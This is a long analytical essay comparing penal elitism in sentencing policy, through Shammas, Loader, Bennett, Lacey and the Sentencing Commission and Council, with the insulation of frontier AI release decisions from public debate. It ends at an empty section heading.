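# Does insulating frontier AI safety decisions from public debate repeat penal elitism's legitimacy problem?

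## What is being compared, and what makes a decision legitimate?

Penal elitism is the belief that experts and officials should set punishment policy, sheltered from public debate and elected politicians. Shammas (2019), a critic of this belief, applied the term in *Penal elitism* to scholars who blame harsh sentencing on populist politics and implicitly prefer to keep the public out. Critics object that penal elitism takes a political decision away from the public, to whom it belongs. The same objection might apply to artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies and regulators decide which of the most capable models to release and how much danger to accept. Two decisions from 2026 illustrate the comparison.

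On 16 April five members of the United States Sentencing Commission, the federal agency that writes sentencing guidelines for judges, held a public meeting that lasted twenty minutes. They adopted seven amendments by voice vote, and nobody took up the chair's repeated invitation to discuss them, according to the transcript of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Meeting* (2026). The guidelines work by levels: facts about a crime push the level up or down, and a table turns the level, together with the defendant's record, into a range of punishment. One amendment deleted 26 such facts that courts hardly ever used. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) show, for instance, the end of a four-level increase for using body armour in another felony. Another amendment raised the dollar amounts in the guidelines to keep up with inflation. That sounds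 like bookkeeping, but the law firm Benesch (2026) told its readers that the new guidelines may bring shorter sentences for fraud and embezzlement. (Judges can still depart from them. A note from another firm, ArentFox Schiff's *Inflation as Good News*, describes the guidelines as advisory, a starting point.)

On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Its safeguards pass certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic had spent months improving them and judged them "robust enough for a general release". A company manager told reporters, in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), that staff had run safety evaluations and that both staff and outsiders had tried to make the model misbehave. In the system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, Anthropic (2026)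 rated the alignment risk (roughly, the danger that the model acts against its makers' intentions) as "very low". Anthropic released the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, even though it had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain.

In both cases, a few specialists made decisions that affect many people, most of whom had no part in them and probably never heard of them. For example, a defendant convicted of fraud does not vote on the loss table, and someone who has never used a chatbot can still lose money to a criminal who uses one. The specialists also used terms, such as levels, ratings and evaluations, that take some effort to learn. But the commissioners and the company gained their power in quite different ways.

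### Three forms of insulation

Insulation is any arrangement that keeps a decision out of reach of voters, elected politicians or public argument. Shammas called the wish to insulate criminal justice in this way "isolationism". Calling a decision insulated does not by itself condemn it. Constitutional courts are insulated from voters by design, and many committed democrats want them to stay that way. Much depends on the form of insulation, and people often confuse three forms that have little to do with each other.

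One source of legitimacy is delegation by law, in which an elected body grants power to an expert body, with a stated purpose, limits and a way to take the power back. The Sentencing Commission, which Congress created in 1984, closely fits this description. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Organization* page, it has seven voting members, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. No more than four may belong to the same party, and at least three must be federal judges. Changing a guideline takes four votes, and Congress can still block the change. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice* (2026) explains that amendments go to Congress by 1 May and take effect on the date the Commission has chosen, usually 1 November, unless Congress acts to stop them. An amendment therefore needs no vote in Congress, which makes this check weaker than it looks.

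Politicians sometimes take back power they have delegated. In England and Wales, the Sentencing Council does a similar job, and in 2025 the Justice Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, objected that some of its guidelines would treat some groups of offenders differently from others. Parliament blocked those guidelines. In *Justice Secretary introduces democratic lock over Sentencing Council*, the UK Government then promised to end a "democratic deficit". Since 22 March 2026, under the *Sentencing Act 2026* (2026), the Council has needed the consent of both the Lord Chancellor (the Justice Secretary's other title) and the Lord Chief Justice before it issues a guideline. Either may refuse, but must give Parliament the reasons. Lawyers have complained, and Counsel's *The politicisation of sentencing guidance in England & Wales* treats the change as a hasty political override made under pressure from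 the opposition. Whether or not they are right, the change was possible only because the Council's power came from a grant that could be amended.

When information is withheld, the public may be free to argue about a decision but lack the facts to argue well. Delegating a decision does not require withholding information about it. The Sentencing Commission streamed its April meeting, and its staff send their research reports to the courts, Congress and the public. If the Commission withheld those reports, it would have the same legal mandate but be much more insulated. Conversely, a company could publish every test it ran on a model and still be the only body with any say over the model's release.

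That last case is insulation by default, or power that a body holds because nobody else has taken it. Congress gave the Commission its job, but no legislature gave Anthropic the job of deciding how dangerous a publicly available model may be. Anthropic made that decision because it built the model. Some regulation does exist. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations present a systemic risk. But many of the measures in the companies' own safety policies are voluntary, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and a company can usually drop what it adopted voluntarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* separates political power from political authority, and a body can have a good deal of political power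 without anyone having given it political authority.

The forms can overlap, but an argument for one does not justify the others. People who want experts to set punishment policy often cite the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates without asking voters. In *Why Greater Public Participation in Criminal Justice?*, Bennett (2016) reports their argument that the committee is a good model because the government gave it the task, its deliberations are transparent and it answers to Parliament. These reasons support delegation, but they do not support a body that is secretive or that nobody appointed.

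### The right to decide

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind or endanger others. People often confuse this with a second, descriptive sense of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that for the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when people believe in it, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law. A survey can measure that belief, but it can't establish whether those in charge have a right to decide, because a usurper may be popular and a properly elected government may be loathed.

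The English reform mixes the two senses of legitimacy. Mahmood defended it as a matter of right, arguing that parliamentarians should set policy because they answer to the people. Yet the Act lets the Lord Chancellor refuse a guideline only where refusal is necessary to maintain public confidence in the criminal justice system, and confidence is a kind of acceptance. With AI, the two senses are even easier to confuse. The huge number of people using chatbots shows that they accept the product, but not that they have given its maker the right to set a level of risk, least of all for people who do not use it. The two senses are not entirely separate, though. The political theorist David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when one can justify it in terms of the beliefs of those under it, which makes what people think part of the standard.

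Applying the word "legitimacy" to a company raises a harder problem. On one leading account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with John Rawls, legitimacy is what justifies coercive political power. On another, it distinguishes an authority that has a right to be obeyed from one that merely gets its way. A company that releases a model coerces nobody and gives no orders, so neither account, read strictly, would apply to it, and a critic would have to object to something else, such as recklessness. Including "endanger" in the definition avoids this result by treating the imposition of danger on others as a use of power that also needs justifying. Recent philosophers do tend to find the restriction to the state too narrow, but the encyclopedia's discussion of this concerns international and global institutions more than firms, so extending the concept to firms needs a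 separate argument.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished two sources of legitimacy, or the right to decide. Input legitimacy comes from people's say in a decision, above all through elections. Output legitimacy comes from rules that solve the problems they are meant to solve. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Schmidt added a source between these two, called throughput, which is the quality of the procedure. It depends on whether the people running the procedure are competent, accountable, open about what they do and willing to hear from outsiders. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt, 2019) equates input with political legitimacy, output with performance and throughput with procedure.

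The Sentencing Commission can supply an example of each. Its input legitimacy runs through the elected President and senators who choose its members, and through the power of Congress to stop an amendment. Output is a matter of whether the amendments work. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) expects its simpler method for defendants convicted on several counts to make sentencing more consistent and reduce litigation, and if courts see neither, the amendment earns no credit on this score. For throughput the Commission can point to two rounds of published proposals, two public hearings and thousands of pages of comment from judges, prisoners and others. In the light of all that, the twenty-minute meeting looks less strange, since most of the arguing had happened elsewhere. (How much of it changed anyone's mind is not something the transcript can settle.)

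A company's decision to release a model can have the same three kinds of legitimacy. Safeguards count as output if they keep criminals from misusing the model, and testing by independent outsiders counts as procedure. Input would require a way for the people at risk, or their representatives, to have a say.

Schmidt thinks input and output can sometimes compensate for each other. People may forgive a remote institution that gets good results, or a clumsy one that they control. A corrupt or biased process undermines both input and output, but an excellent process does little to make up for bad policy or a missing vote. Part of this is a claim about what the public can be persuaded of, so it is evidence about whether people accept an institution more than about whether it has the right to decide.

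Output is also the most disputed of the three, and the one experts rely on most. A surgeon who operates on a patient who has refused, and cures them, achieves a good result but still had no right to operate. Some theorists think good government without consent is similar, in that it is desirable but not for that reason legitimate. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz disagrees. He argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by relying on their own judgement. If Raz is right, superior knowledge can be part of what gives someone the right to decide.

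### Models and thresholds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so the models that qualify change as capabilities improve. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, none of which would qualify now.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers extra safeguards or a halt, for instance the ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A risk threshold is the probability and severity of harm above which an activity is judged unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

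AI companies mostly use capability thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls them the most common approach, and *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which counted at least 12 companies with published or announced safety frameworks, found that their risk thresholds were often implicit. The terms can be confusing, because OpenAI at one time used the name "risk thresholds" for limits it had defined by capability. A risk threshold makes the accepted amount of harm explicit, so anyone can dispute it, whereas readers of a capability threshold have to infer what amount its authors were prepared to accept, if they ever settled on one.

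### What it would mean for the criticism to carry over

The criticism of penal elitism carries over to AI only if the premises that support it in the case of punishment are also true of AI. Showing that a small group makes the decisions, in technical language and at a distance from the public, is not enough. The same description fits the engineers who certify aircraft and the economists who set interest rates, and few people think that all of them hold their power illegitimately.

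Bennett sets out two of those premises. The first is that criminal justice exists to serve the public, so making its policy remains the public's business. The second is that authority in a state comes from the people, so no institution may act in their name without their authorization. The political theorist Albert Dzur, whose work Bennett discusses, adds that an expert committee on sentencing would probably make political decisions as well as technical ones, and that the political ones belong to the public. Each of these claims needs checking separately. Bennett's second premise, for example, concerns state institutions, so it clearly applies to a government regulator, but a private company acts in its own name.

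If a premise fails, another might replace it, such as the principle that nobody may expose strangers to serious danger without their agreement. That would be a new argument with its own difficulties (drivers expose strangers to danger every day), and a critic who used it could not rely on the support that the original premise has in the case of punishment. The criticism could also apply only in part, for example to regulators but not to companies, or to choosing an acceptable risk but not to running the tests. Even if it failed entirely, that would not give the companies a right to decide. Their decisions might lack legitimacy for a reason that never arises with a body like the Sentencing Commission, which a statute authorizes.

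## What is wrong with leaving punishment to experts, according to its critics?

For roughly the first seventy years of the twentieth century, a small circle set penal policy in England and Wales. The criminologist Ian Loader (2007), in *Has Liberal Criminology ‘Lost’?*, counts among them Home Office civil servants, senior justice practitioners and researchers from the then tiny field of criminology. They tried to control crime while treating offenders humanely, and they settled policy by discussing it among themselves until they agreed. They managed public opinion, sometimes led it, and generally kept it from influencing the courts and prisons.

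Loader (2006), in *Fall of the 'Platonic Guardians'*, had earlier named this way of governing after the philosophers who rule the ideal city in Plato's *Republic*. For that article he interviewed retired officials, penal reformers and criminologists at length. The guardians believed the state had a duty to offenders, and to everyone else, to find treatments that would lead offenders back to law-abiding lives. They also thought a civilised government should not punish out of vengeance, which gave them a principled reason to keep the public out of penal policy. Loader is a critic, but he would keep one part of their outlook, the wish to protect offenders and the public itself from uncontrolled anger.

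Other countries had similar arrangements. In 1970 every American state used indeterminate sentencing, which aimed at rehabilitation and tailored each prison term to the offender's circumstances and needs. According to Tonry (2013), Americans regarded this as professional work, best left to knowledgeable officials "behind closed doors". In Finland no more than 25 civil servants, judges, administrators and academics reduced an unusually large prison population, often meeting informally and sometimes in one another's homes. Ryan (2010), in *Policy making Processes, Mobilising Consent, and Contesting Penal Populism*, takes this example from the criminologist Andrew Rutherford, who admired it. Ryan's own research found much the same pattern in England and Wales, where a small, unrepresentative community of reformers deliberately kept out a public they thought irrational.

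### How the guardians lost their hold

The English guardians' main claim to authority was knowing how to reform people. The idea that "nothing works" in the treatment of offenders, which spread in the 1970s, first seriously weakened that claim. Crime also kept rising until the mid-1990s. In the 1980s politicians took up law and order as a cause, and in 1993 the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, announced that prison works. Critics called the new style penal populism, meaning that politicians compete for votes by promising harsher punishment in the name of the people. As a measure of the change, Loader notes that Parliament passed 43 Acts on crime and punishment in the hundred years before 1997, and 53 in the ten years after.

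Ryan puts most of the weight on a decline in deference. Better-educated people with more sources of information no longer choose between two sets of leaders every few years and then leave them to get on with it. He cites the campaign for "Sarah's Law", which followed the killing of a girl named Sarah Payne and at first demanded a public register of paedophiles. Ryan thinks the proposal was far too simple, but the government had to negotiate with people who belonged to none of its advisory committees. (Loader, speaking three years earlier, cited the government's refusal to pass such a law as a sign that populism did not always win.)

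This history does not show that the guardians had no right to decide. Ryan says he is not much interested in whether they were arrogant. He claims that such a group can no longer keep its influence in a large modern democracy. That is a claim about acceptance, and the record on it is mixed. The Sentencing Council in England and Wales lost much of its independence in 2026 after a public row, as he would have predicted. But the United States Sentencing Commission, which is about as remote from ordinary voters, has lasted more than forty years.

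In *The Affects of Punishment*, Loader objects to insulating penal policy from public debate both in principle and in practice. He calls it elitist because it assumes that experts talking among themselves will produce better policy than open public argument. He also expects it to fail, because people whose anger is ignored get angrier, and an authoritarian politician can then exploit them. The two-page article offers no data for this prediction, but a critic who is wrong about the backlash could still be right that the decision belongs to the public.

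### Shammas's four properties

Ryan and Loader wrote about officials, whereas Shammas criticizes the scholars who blame populism for harsh sentencing. He finds four properties in their outlook: isolationism, scientism, a narrow idea of politics and a thin idea of populism.

Shammas (2026), in *Punishment and technocracy*, calls isolationism undemocratic. Isolationism is the wish to insulate decisions about punishment from the public, with what he calls "buffers". Jeremy Bentham raised a similar worry in 1776, when he complained that if judges could annul laws, power would pass from an assembly that the people had some share in choosing to men they had no share in choosing. Shammas also asks whether those who want experts to run punishment would want them to set taxes, start wars or decide what to spend on schools. He suspects not, though he admits this is speculation, and he says they seldom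 give good reasons for treating punishment as a special case.

The challenge is fair but less damaging than it looks. Democracies already insulate several things besides punishment, including interest rates and constitutional rights, so a defender needs to show only that punishment resembles those cases more than it resembles taxation, not that it is unique. One possible difference is that most voters pay tax and feel it when the rate goes up, whereas few expect to go to prison. That is a reason for insulating punishment, though whether it is a sufficient one is a matter for the other side of the debate.

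Shammas uses "scientism" to mean overrating scientific reason and dismissing the public as emotional or simple-minded. Loader's lecture makes a better argument. He imagines a sincere technocrat who wants governments to adopt only crime policies that researchers have tested and found effective. But a policy can cut crime and still leave a society worse off, for instance by taking away liberties or making people trust the police less. We cannot tell from crime rates how much liberty a given reduction is worth. Loader also warns liberals who oppose prison on the ground that it does not work. If new research showed that it did, they would have to give up either their position or their argument, and they would already have taught the public that only effectiveness matters.

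This shows that experts on crime are not experts on what crime policy should aim at. It does not follow that the public should choose the aims, because elected politicians could choose them and leave the methods to specialists. Loader is also careful to say that the argument does not justify ignoring the evidence.

Shammas also distrusts experts because they have ideologies of their own. Many penal elitists are liberals who expect experts to be lenient, and he has used two historical cases to show that this is unsafe. The first is Norway's prosecution of Nazi collaborators after the Second World War. In his reading, professional elites produced harsh penal policy themselves and justified it by invoking a public demand for severity that they had helped to define. The other case is Minnesota, which set up a commission to write sentencing guidelines around 1980. He takes it to show that professionals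 can fight for retribution (giving offenders what they deserve) as readily as for rehabilitation. He also points out that a person can become an expert simply by getting an expert's job. For example, after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American occupation authority appointed graduates in their early twenties, with no relevant experience, to supervise the national budget.

The two cases are not enough to prove his point. He concedes that the Norwegian trials were a response to an extraordinary betrayal and a short interlude in a century of mild sentencing. It is also hard to separate what the professionals wanted from what everyone else wanted. Seemann's *Mentalities of War, Mentalities of Peace* studies how the official case for executing collaborators interacted with a public argument over whether executions were moral or necessary. In Minnesota's case, retribution need not mean severity,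 because a fixed term that matches the crime can be shorter than an open-ended one that lasts until officials think the prisoner has reformed. A defender of insulation can also admit that experts are sometimes harsh, and need only show that they are usually less harsh than politicians looking for votes. Two examples cannot settle whether they are.

Shammas argues that moving sentencing to a commission does not take it out of politics, because politics is not limited to parliaments, parties and elections. It also includes symbolic power, roughly the ability to get one's own way of describing the world accepted as natural. A commission that ranks fraud below burglary, for example, has made a political choice, even if no politician was involved. This seems right, but it is not enough to show that the public should decide sentencing. Symbolic power is everywhere in social life, including in hospitals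 and universities, and nobody wants to put every use of it to a vote, so we still need a way to tell which political choices belong to the public.

Finally, Shammas thinks penal elitists give the word "populism" too thin a meaning. He sees populism as an ideology that promises to protect people from the harms of neoliberal capitalism but fails to offer a plausible alternative to rule by markets. If he is right, a demand for longer sentences may be partly a demand for security that people could not get elsewhere, and calling it populist does not answer it.

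This charge does not fit everyone who uses the term. In *Penal populism and populist politics*, Pratt (2026) argues that penal populism did make policy harsher in most liberal democracies from the 1990s. But he also traces it to economic upheaval, describing it as an attempt to hold societies together when neoliberal reforms were dividing them. He thinks the attempt failed and that penal populism has since merged into a wider populist movement that threatens democracy. Pratt and Shammas therefore agree on much of the cause, but they differ over how far public opinion drives policy. Shammas objects above all to treating the public as inherently punitive, experts as inherently rational, and politicians and the media as equally fixed in their roles.

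### More democracy as the remedy

If the public is not punitive by nature, the harsh laws that democratic politics has so often produced need another explanation. Albert Dzur, whose account Bennett sets out at length, thinks penal populism comes from too little democracy. It spread at about the time social scientists began to worry that people were withdrawing from civic life, so the public was pressing hard on one issue while taking less part in public affairs generally.

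Dzur borrows Harry Boyte's distinction between mobilising citizens and organising them. Professionals mobilise people with petitions, canvassing and protest marches. They write the message, caricature the enemy and ask for very little besides a signature or a vote. Organising is slower, because people meet face to face, work on a problem over a long period and have to make some of the decisions themselves. A voter who hears only a slogan about dangerous criminals may respond sensibly to it. The fault is that politicians presented the question badly and the voter never had to decide what should happen to a particular person.

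Under California's "three strikes" law, a third conviction could bring 25 years to life even for a fairly minor felony. Proposition 66, on the ballot in November 2004, would have required the third crime to be serious or violent. Polls a few weeks earlier showed it well ahead. Then its opponents, including Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, paid for a burst of advertising, and it lost with about 47 per cent of the vote. A penal elitist might conclude that voters were punitive, or at least too easily frightened to be trusted. Dzur's distinction suggests that Californians had been mobilised, and that they learned little about the prisoners concerned from a few weeks of advertisements. The swing also fits Shammas's claim that popular attitudes depend on historical circumstances.

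Dzur favours the jury as an alternative. He wants lay people inside institutions, where they would make the work less efficient but also less rigid, a mixture he calls "rational disorganisation". Professionals would stay, since he thinks an institution suffers when either group dominates. He rejects the legal scholar Nicola Lacey's proposal for a commission of experts. Perhaps no government has the political strength to create one, and if one did, the commission would struggle to keep the support of people it had never involved. It would also treat citizens as incapable of moderation and excuse them from caring what happens to those they punish. Dzur argues that the public has a stake in how the state responds to crimes because they are traditionally "public wrongs".

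However, his remedy might not produce the close attention that Dzur admires in jurors, which may come from focusing on an individual case. Juries normally hear about one defendant for days before deciding whether that person is guilty. A jury asked to write a table of penalties would be setting policy for thousands of people it will never meet. Bennett also leaves open whether enough people would want to take part.

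Dzur was not alone in looking for a third option. In 2000, the legal scholar Gerry Johnstone published an article whose title asked whether penal policy making should be elitist, populist or participatory. Loader prefers what he calls redirection, in which citizens would bring their anger into public forums, tell their stories and press their claims, and then have to face the arguments of others. Restorative justice, in which offenders meet the people they have harmed, already does something like this in individual cases. Loader admits that his proposal is dangerous and that he can't guarantee the outcome. He is betting that people are angry partly because they can only watch, and that taking part would make them less angry.

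### Bennett's eight arguments

People might favour participation for its results or for its own sake. Bennett takes two conceptions of democracy from the political theorist David Held. On the "protective" conception, democratic procedures are good because they protect people's rights. On the "developmental" conception, taking part in public life is itself part of living well, so it might be worth having even if the results were somewhat worse. Bennett calls himself a critical friend of the participatory side. He constructs eight arguments that side could use and finds a difficulty in each.

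Three of the critics' arguments are meant only to show that lay people could do what a commission of experts is supposed to do. According to the defusion thesis, a jury, or a commission with many lay members, would take punishment out of electoral politics just as well as an expert commission. Bennett replies that "just as well" depends on what else one values, so the thesis will not persuade anyone until the other arguments have been established.

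The legitimacy thesis goes further, holding that the people are the source of authority and so must authorise the use of collective force. On this view, a referendum could not handle the details of sentencing and elections have done harm, but a majority of citizens chosen by lot could stand in for everyone. Bennett objects that the thesis needs a theory of what legitimacy is and how a body can gain it. He also argues that it does not refute the rival view, because a commission appointed by an elected legislature would seem to have democratic authority too. To refute that view, a critic would have to show that elections do not pass legitimacy on to the decisions of those elected. That is hard to show, and much of the objection in principle depends on it.

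According to the fairness thesis, which draws on the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, competent, careful people will go on disagreeing about some political questions, and the fair response is to give each of them an equal say, even if another method would get the answer right more often. But it would be odd to vote on whether longer prison sentences reduce crime, though the answer matters to how the state uses its power. Bennett concludes that fairness does count in some decisions, and that its defenders still have to say which ones and why.

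Two more arguments concern what might go wrong with a commission of experts. One, the efficacy thesis, is that criminal justice needs public support and gets it best by letting the public take part. Bennett doubts both claims, because modern citizens are used to distant agencies and large companies running much of their lives, and because distance sometimes allows an institution to lead, as when the United Kingdom abolished capital punishment against public opinion.

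The civic schoolhouse thesis, a name Bennett takes from Dzur, is that people who share in hard decisions learn how hard those decisions are and acquire the skills of government. One worry is that some people will not take the job seriously, and the person whose fate they decide will suffer as a result. Bennett wants more evidence on whether responsibility makes people deliberate with care. He does quote a judge, Lord McCluskey, who had seen people who might call for hanging when they read the newspapers become thoughtful jurors after several days of evidence. But this is one judge's experience, and it concerns trials rather than policy.

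Bennett thinks the participatory case depends on the remaining three arguments. The most important is the correction thesis, which says that many decisions in criminal justice are value judgements, and that ordinary people make these at least as accurately as officials, perhaps more so. An official often decides alone, whereas jurors can challenge one another. An official who has seen a thousand burglars may also stop seeing each one as an individual, and has to follow procedures that leave out details that matter. Testing the thesis would require a standard for correct decisions and a controlled comparison between officials and lay people, and Bennett thinks it unlikely that anyone has such evidence or could get it. He also points out that institutions may learn good practice that a newcomer lacks. If the correction thesis is true, the other arguments become much more attractive, because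 participation would not make decisions less accurate. Otherwise, the critics have to say how many worse decisions they would accept for the sake of fairness or civic virtue.

According to the "rule of men not law" thesis, general rules cannot foresee everything, and a defendant whom officials process under a rule may reasonably feel that nobody looked at his situation. Jurors who respond to him as a person treat him better, even when the rule would have produced the right result. But the rule of law lets people claim their rights in court instead of hoping for kindness. Bennett replies for the participatory side that a defendant can have a right to honest and conscientious consideration, which is neither a mechanical rule nor a favour. This reply relies heavily on the character of whoever considers the case. It is also of little use outside individual cases, since a body that writes general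 rules has no defendant in front of it.

The special role responsibility thesis starts with an analogy to family life. A son whose mother is ill may know that paid nurses would look after her better than he could, and still be wrong to leave everything to them. On this view, citizens have a similar duty towards their society's "dirty business". If they make rules and punish those who break them, they should face the consequences themselves, with help from experts. Bennett finds this plausible in some cases but asks how widely it applies. Most people think it is fine to leave surgery to surgeons, so a defender of the thesis would have to explain why punishment is different. It may be different because a community punishes its own members deliberately and in everybody's name.

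### What the criticism depends on

These arguments do not stand or fall together. The objection in principle, that experts are taking a decision that belongs to the public, needs three premises:

1. The decisions rest partly on values, so technical knowledge cannot settle them.
2. They are the public's business, because the activity exists to serve the public and uses power that comes from the people.
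3. The people have not validly handed the decisions over. Either nobody with democratic authority has delegated them, or the delegation is not enough, perhaps because citizens have a duty to take part themselves.

The objection in practice, that leaving punishment to experts works badly, needs evidence on four further points:

4. Experts have biases and ideologies of their own, so they do not reliably protect the people whom insulation is meant to protect.
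5. Ordinary citizens who have time, information and real responsibility judge questions of value about as well as experts do.
6. There is a workable way to involve them that avoids the incentives of an election campaign.
7. Excluding the public causes resentment, which in the end brings the arrangement down or makes policy worse.

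## What can be said for insulating punishment from politics?

Defenders of insulation usually argue first from the effect of elections on punishment, rather than from the wisdom of experts. In 1978 an official panel in Britain, the Advisory Council on the Penal System, reviewed maximum prison terms and recommended shorter ones. Its proposals failed without anyone having to refute them. As Garland (2021) recounts in *What's Wrong with Penal Populism?*, the press was hostile, the Labour government did not act on the proposals, and the Conservatives effectively disbanded the Council after winning the next year's election.

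### The contest to look tough

Lacey (2013), in *Humanizing the Criminal Justice Machine*, loosely compares the contest between parties over crime to a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose the leaders of two parties privately agree that prison terms are long enough. If one proposes longer terms, she may take votes from the other, who then has to match her or look soft. They end up level in the polls, with longer sentences that neither wanted, and neither can safely back down first. Prisoners, who have the most to lose, have little influence on the contest because they are few and often cannot vote.

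In *Criminal (In)Justice and Democracy in America*, a reply to Lacey, Bibas (2013) complains that the label makes harsh punishment look like a result of pure logic, regardless of a country's history and culture. This is a fair criticism of the label, but Lacey does not think all democracies are equally vulnerable to democratic pressure on punishment. Neither do Franklin Zimring and David Johnson, whom Garland quotes. They think the United States is unusually vulnerable because of federalism, the election of judges and prosecutors, and a high level of life-threatening violence.

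Some of the best evidence that elections affect sentencing comes from American judges. Courts often assign cases at random, and judges within one state can face different electoral pressures, so researchers can compare their sentences without worrying much that some judges heard more serious cases. According to the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago, several studies have shown that electoral pressure tends to make judges more punitive. The studies do not show that voters wanted every longer sentence, since a judge may be thinking of the one notorious case that an opponent could put in an advertisement.

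Legislators can misread the public too. In *Undemocratic Crimes*, Robinson and a co-author argue that elected American legislatures have regularly adopted rules that conflict with ordinary people's sense of justice, including three-strikes laws and the prosecution of children as adults. They found in the legislative records that the causes included pressure from interest groups and mistakes about what the community thought. If they are right, punishment could be insulated from elections and still reflect the public's values.

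Levine, who writes about civic participation, describes such a case in Oklahoma. In the 1990s the League of Women Voters held meetings across the state with nearly 1,000 people. Many were angry about the cost of prisons and favoured prevention and rehabilitation, and the politicians who attended changed their minds about what would be popular. A bill to reduce certain felonies to misdemeanours then passed by wide margins. The legislature repealed it after law-enforcement officials lobbied against it, so in this case the professionals favoured the harsher policy.

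### Buffers, boards and the Bank of England

In *Penal Populism and Public Opinion* (2003), which covers five countries, Julian Roberts and colleagues called for a "policy buffer" between politicians and sentencing. The buffer would be a body that develops policy without having to win votes.

Zimring has defended sentencing expertise for its effect on the public. He and Johnson argue that citizens hold back from demanding that offenders be locked up indefinitely as long as they believe the government knows more than they do about matters such as who is still dangerous or who has responded to treatment. Once they stop believing this, they consider anybody's opinion as good as a parole board's, and arrangements that allow leniency lose their protection. Awkwardly for the argument, the protection would work just as well if the experts knew very little, provided that people believed they knew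 a lot. The argument also helps explain why the idea that "nothing works" did the English guardians so much damage.

The philosopher Philip Pettit is more concerned with outrage. A lenient policy may work well overall, but sooner or later someone who benefited from it will commit a terrible crime. Newspapers will report that crime, but they can't report the crimes the policy prevented. A minister who defends the policy then looks heartless, so elected ministers find it hard to keep any lenient policy for long, however good its record. Pettit would give sentencing to a board at arm's length from the legislature. He thinks this can be democratic. In his view, people need to be able to challenge what a government does as well as choose who governs, and a board that has to give reasons may be easier to challenge than a minister who follows the headlines.

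Lacey's plan is the most detailed, and Bennett quotes it at length. First, the two main parties would agree not to compete over criminal justice, or at least over key parts of it such as the size of the prison system. That addresses the dilemma directly, since neither side has to back down alone. A Royal Commission or something broader would then hold a wide debate that included many social groups and covered policies outside criminal justice. Once the government had carried out the Commission's conclusions, permanent institutions would develop particular areas of policy. Lacey's model is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which Gordon Brown set up as Chancellor of the Exchequer. She thinks it has won remarkable public and political support.

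The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has nine members, five from the Bank and four from outside it. Parliament delegated the setting of interest rates to the committee in the Bank of England Act 1998. The Act makes price stability the main objective, which the government defines each year, currently as 2 per cent inflation. The members normally vote eight times a year, and the Bank publishes the minutes and each member's vote. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target, the Governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why. Members also answer questions from a committee of MPs, and the Treasury can temporarily take over in extreme circumstances.

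Elected politicians set the 2 per cent inflation target and the Bank's committee tries to hit it, but it is less clear what a penal version would aim at. A government could do something fairly similar by setting a maximum prison population and leaving a board to keep within it. But that limit would not settle how long a rapist should serve compared with a burglar, and a board that decided this would be choosing ends as well as means. Lacey may have seen this difficulty, because she wants her institutions to combine expertise with "wide representation", which the Bank's committee does not attempt. Bennett mentions that NICE, the institute that sets health policy in the UK, already mixes expert and lay members.

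### Four replies to the charge that this is undemocratic

Bennett identifies four replies that a defender of insulation could make. The bluntest is that democracy matters little here, because the public lacks the necessary expertise and it would be mad to let fools steer a ship that has a qualified captain. This reply comes closest to what critics mean by penal elitism. But a captain knows how to reach a port and does not usually choose which one, so the reply does little to answer Loader's point that an expert on crime is not an expert on what crime policy should aim at.

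A defender who thinks better of democracy can say that it is one value among several, which is Lacey's own view. Popular control can conflict with respect for rights or with keeping offenders inside the community. Where a public has used its power badly, perhaps for reasons built into its institutions, it may be best on balance to take some of that power away. A defender who argues this way is open about the loss of popular control. But somebody has to judge that the public has used its power badly, and the people most eager to make that judgment may be those who would receive the power.

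A defender of insulation can also dispute what democracy is. If democracy rests on the equality of citizens, a constitutional court that stops a majority from denying some of them basic rights is not undemocratic. A sentencing board could use this argument when it protects prisoners from degrading treatment. The argument hardly applies when the board decides whether a burglar should serve two years or three, because either sentence is compatible with everyone's basic equality.

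The remaining reply is that democracy allows delegation. Bennett compares democratic authorisation to consent. Taking my bicycle is theft unless I have said you can take it. Likewise, a board does not usurp the people's authority if they have authorised it to do the job. This is the strongest of the four replies because it accepts the critics' own premise that authority comes from the people. It also does not depend on the public being ignorant or cruel, since someone who could do her own accounts may still hire an accountant.

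Bennett thinks that delegating sentencing to a board would be legitimate if democracy required only collective authorisation. Dzur and others think democracy involves more than that, such as a duty to take part. Bennett also cites the political theorist John McCormick, who argues that elections favour the wealthy, to challenge the idea that elections pass on the people's authority. But if this objection makes a sentencing board illegitimate, it does the same to the sentencing laws that a parliament passes itself.

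A more practical difficulty is that consent normally has to be revocable. If the people can easily take the power back, the claim that they have only lent it is stronger, but the board has less protection when a politician wants to look tough. The Sentencing Council in England and Wales had a good claim to hold its power on loan, and in 2026 Parliament gave ministers a veto over its guidelines. Defenders of a buffer have to choose a point between a board that Parliament can overrule in a week and one that it can't overrule at all.

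### Is the public harsher than the experts?

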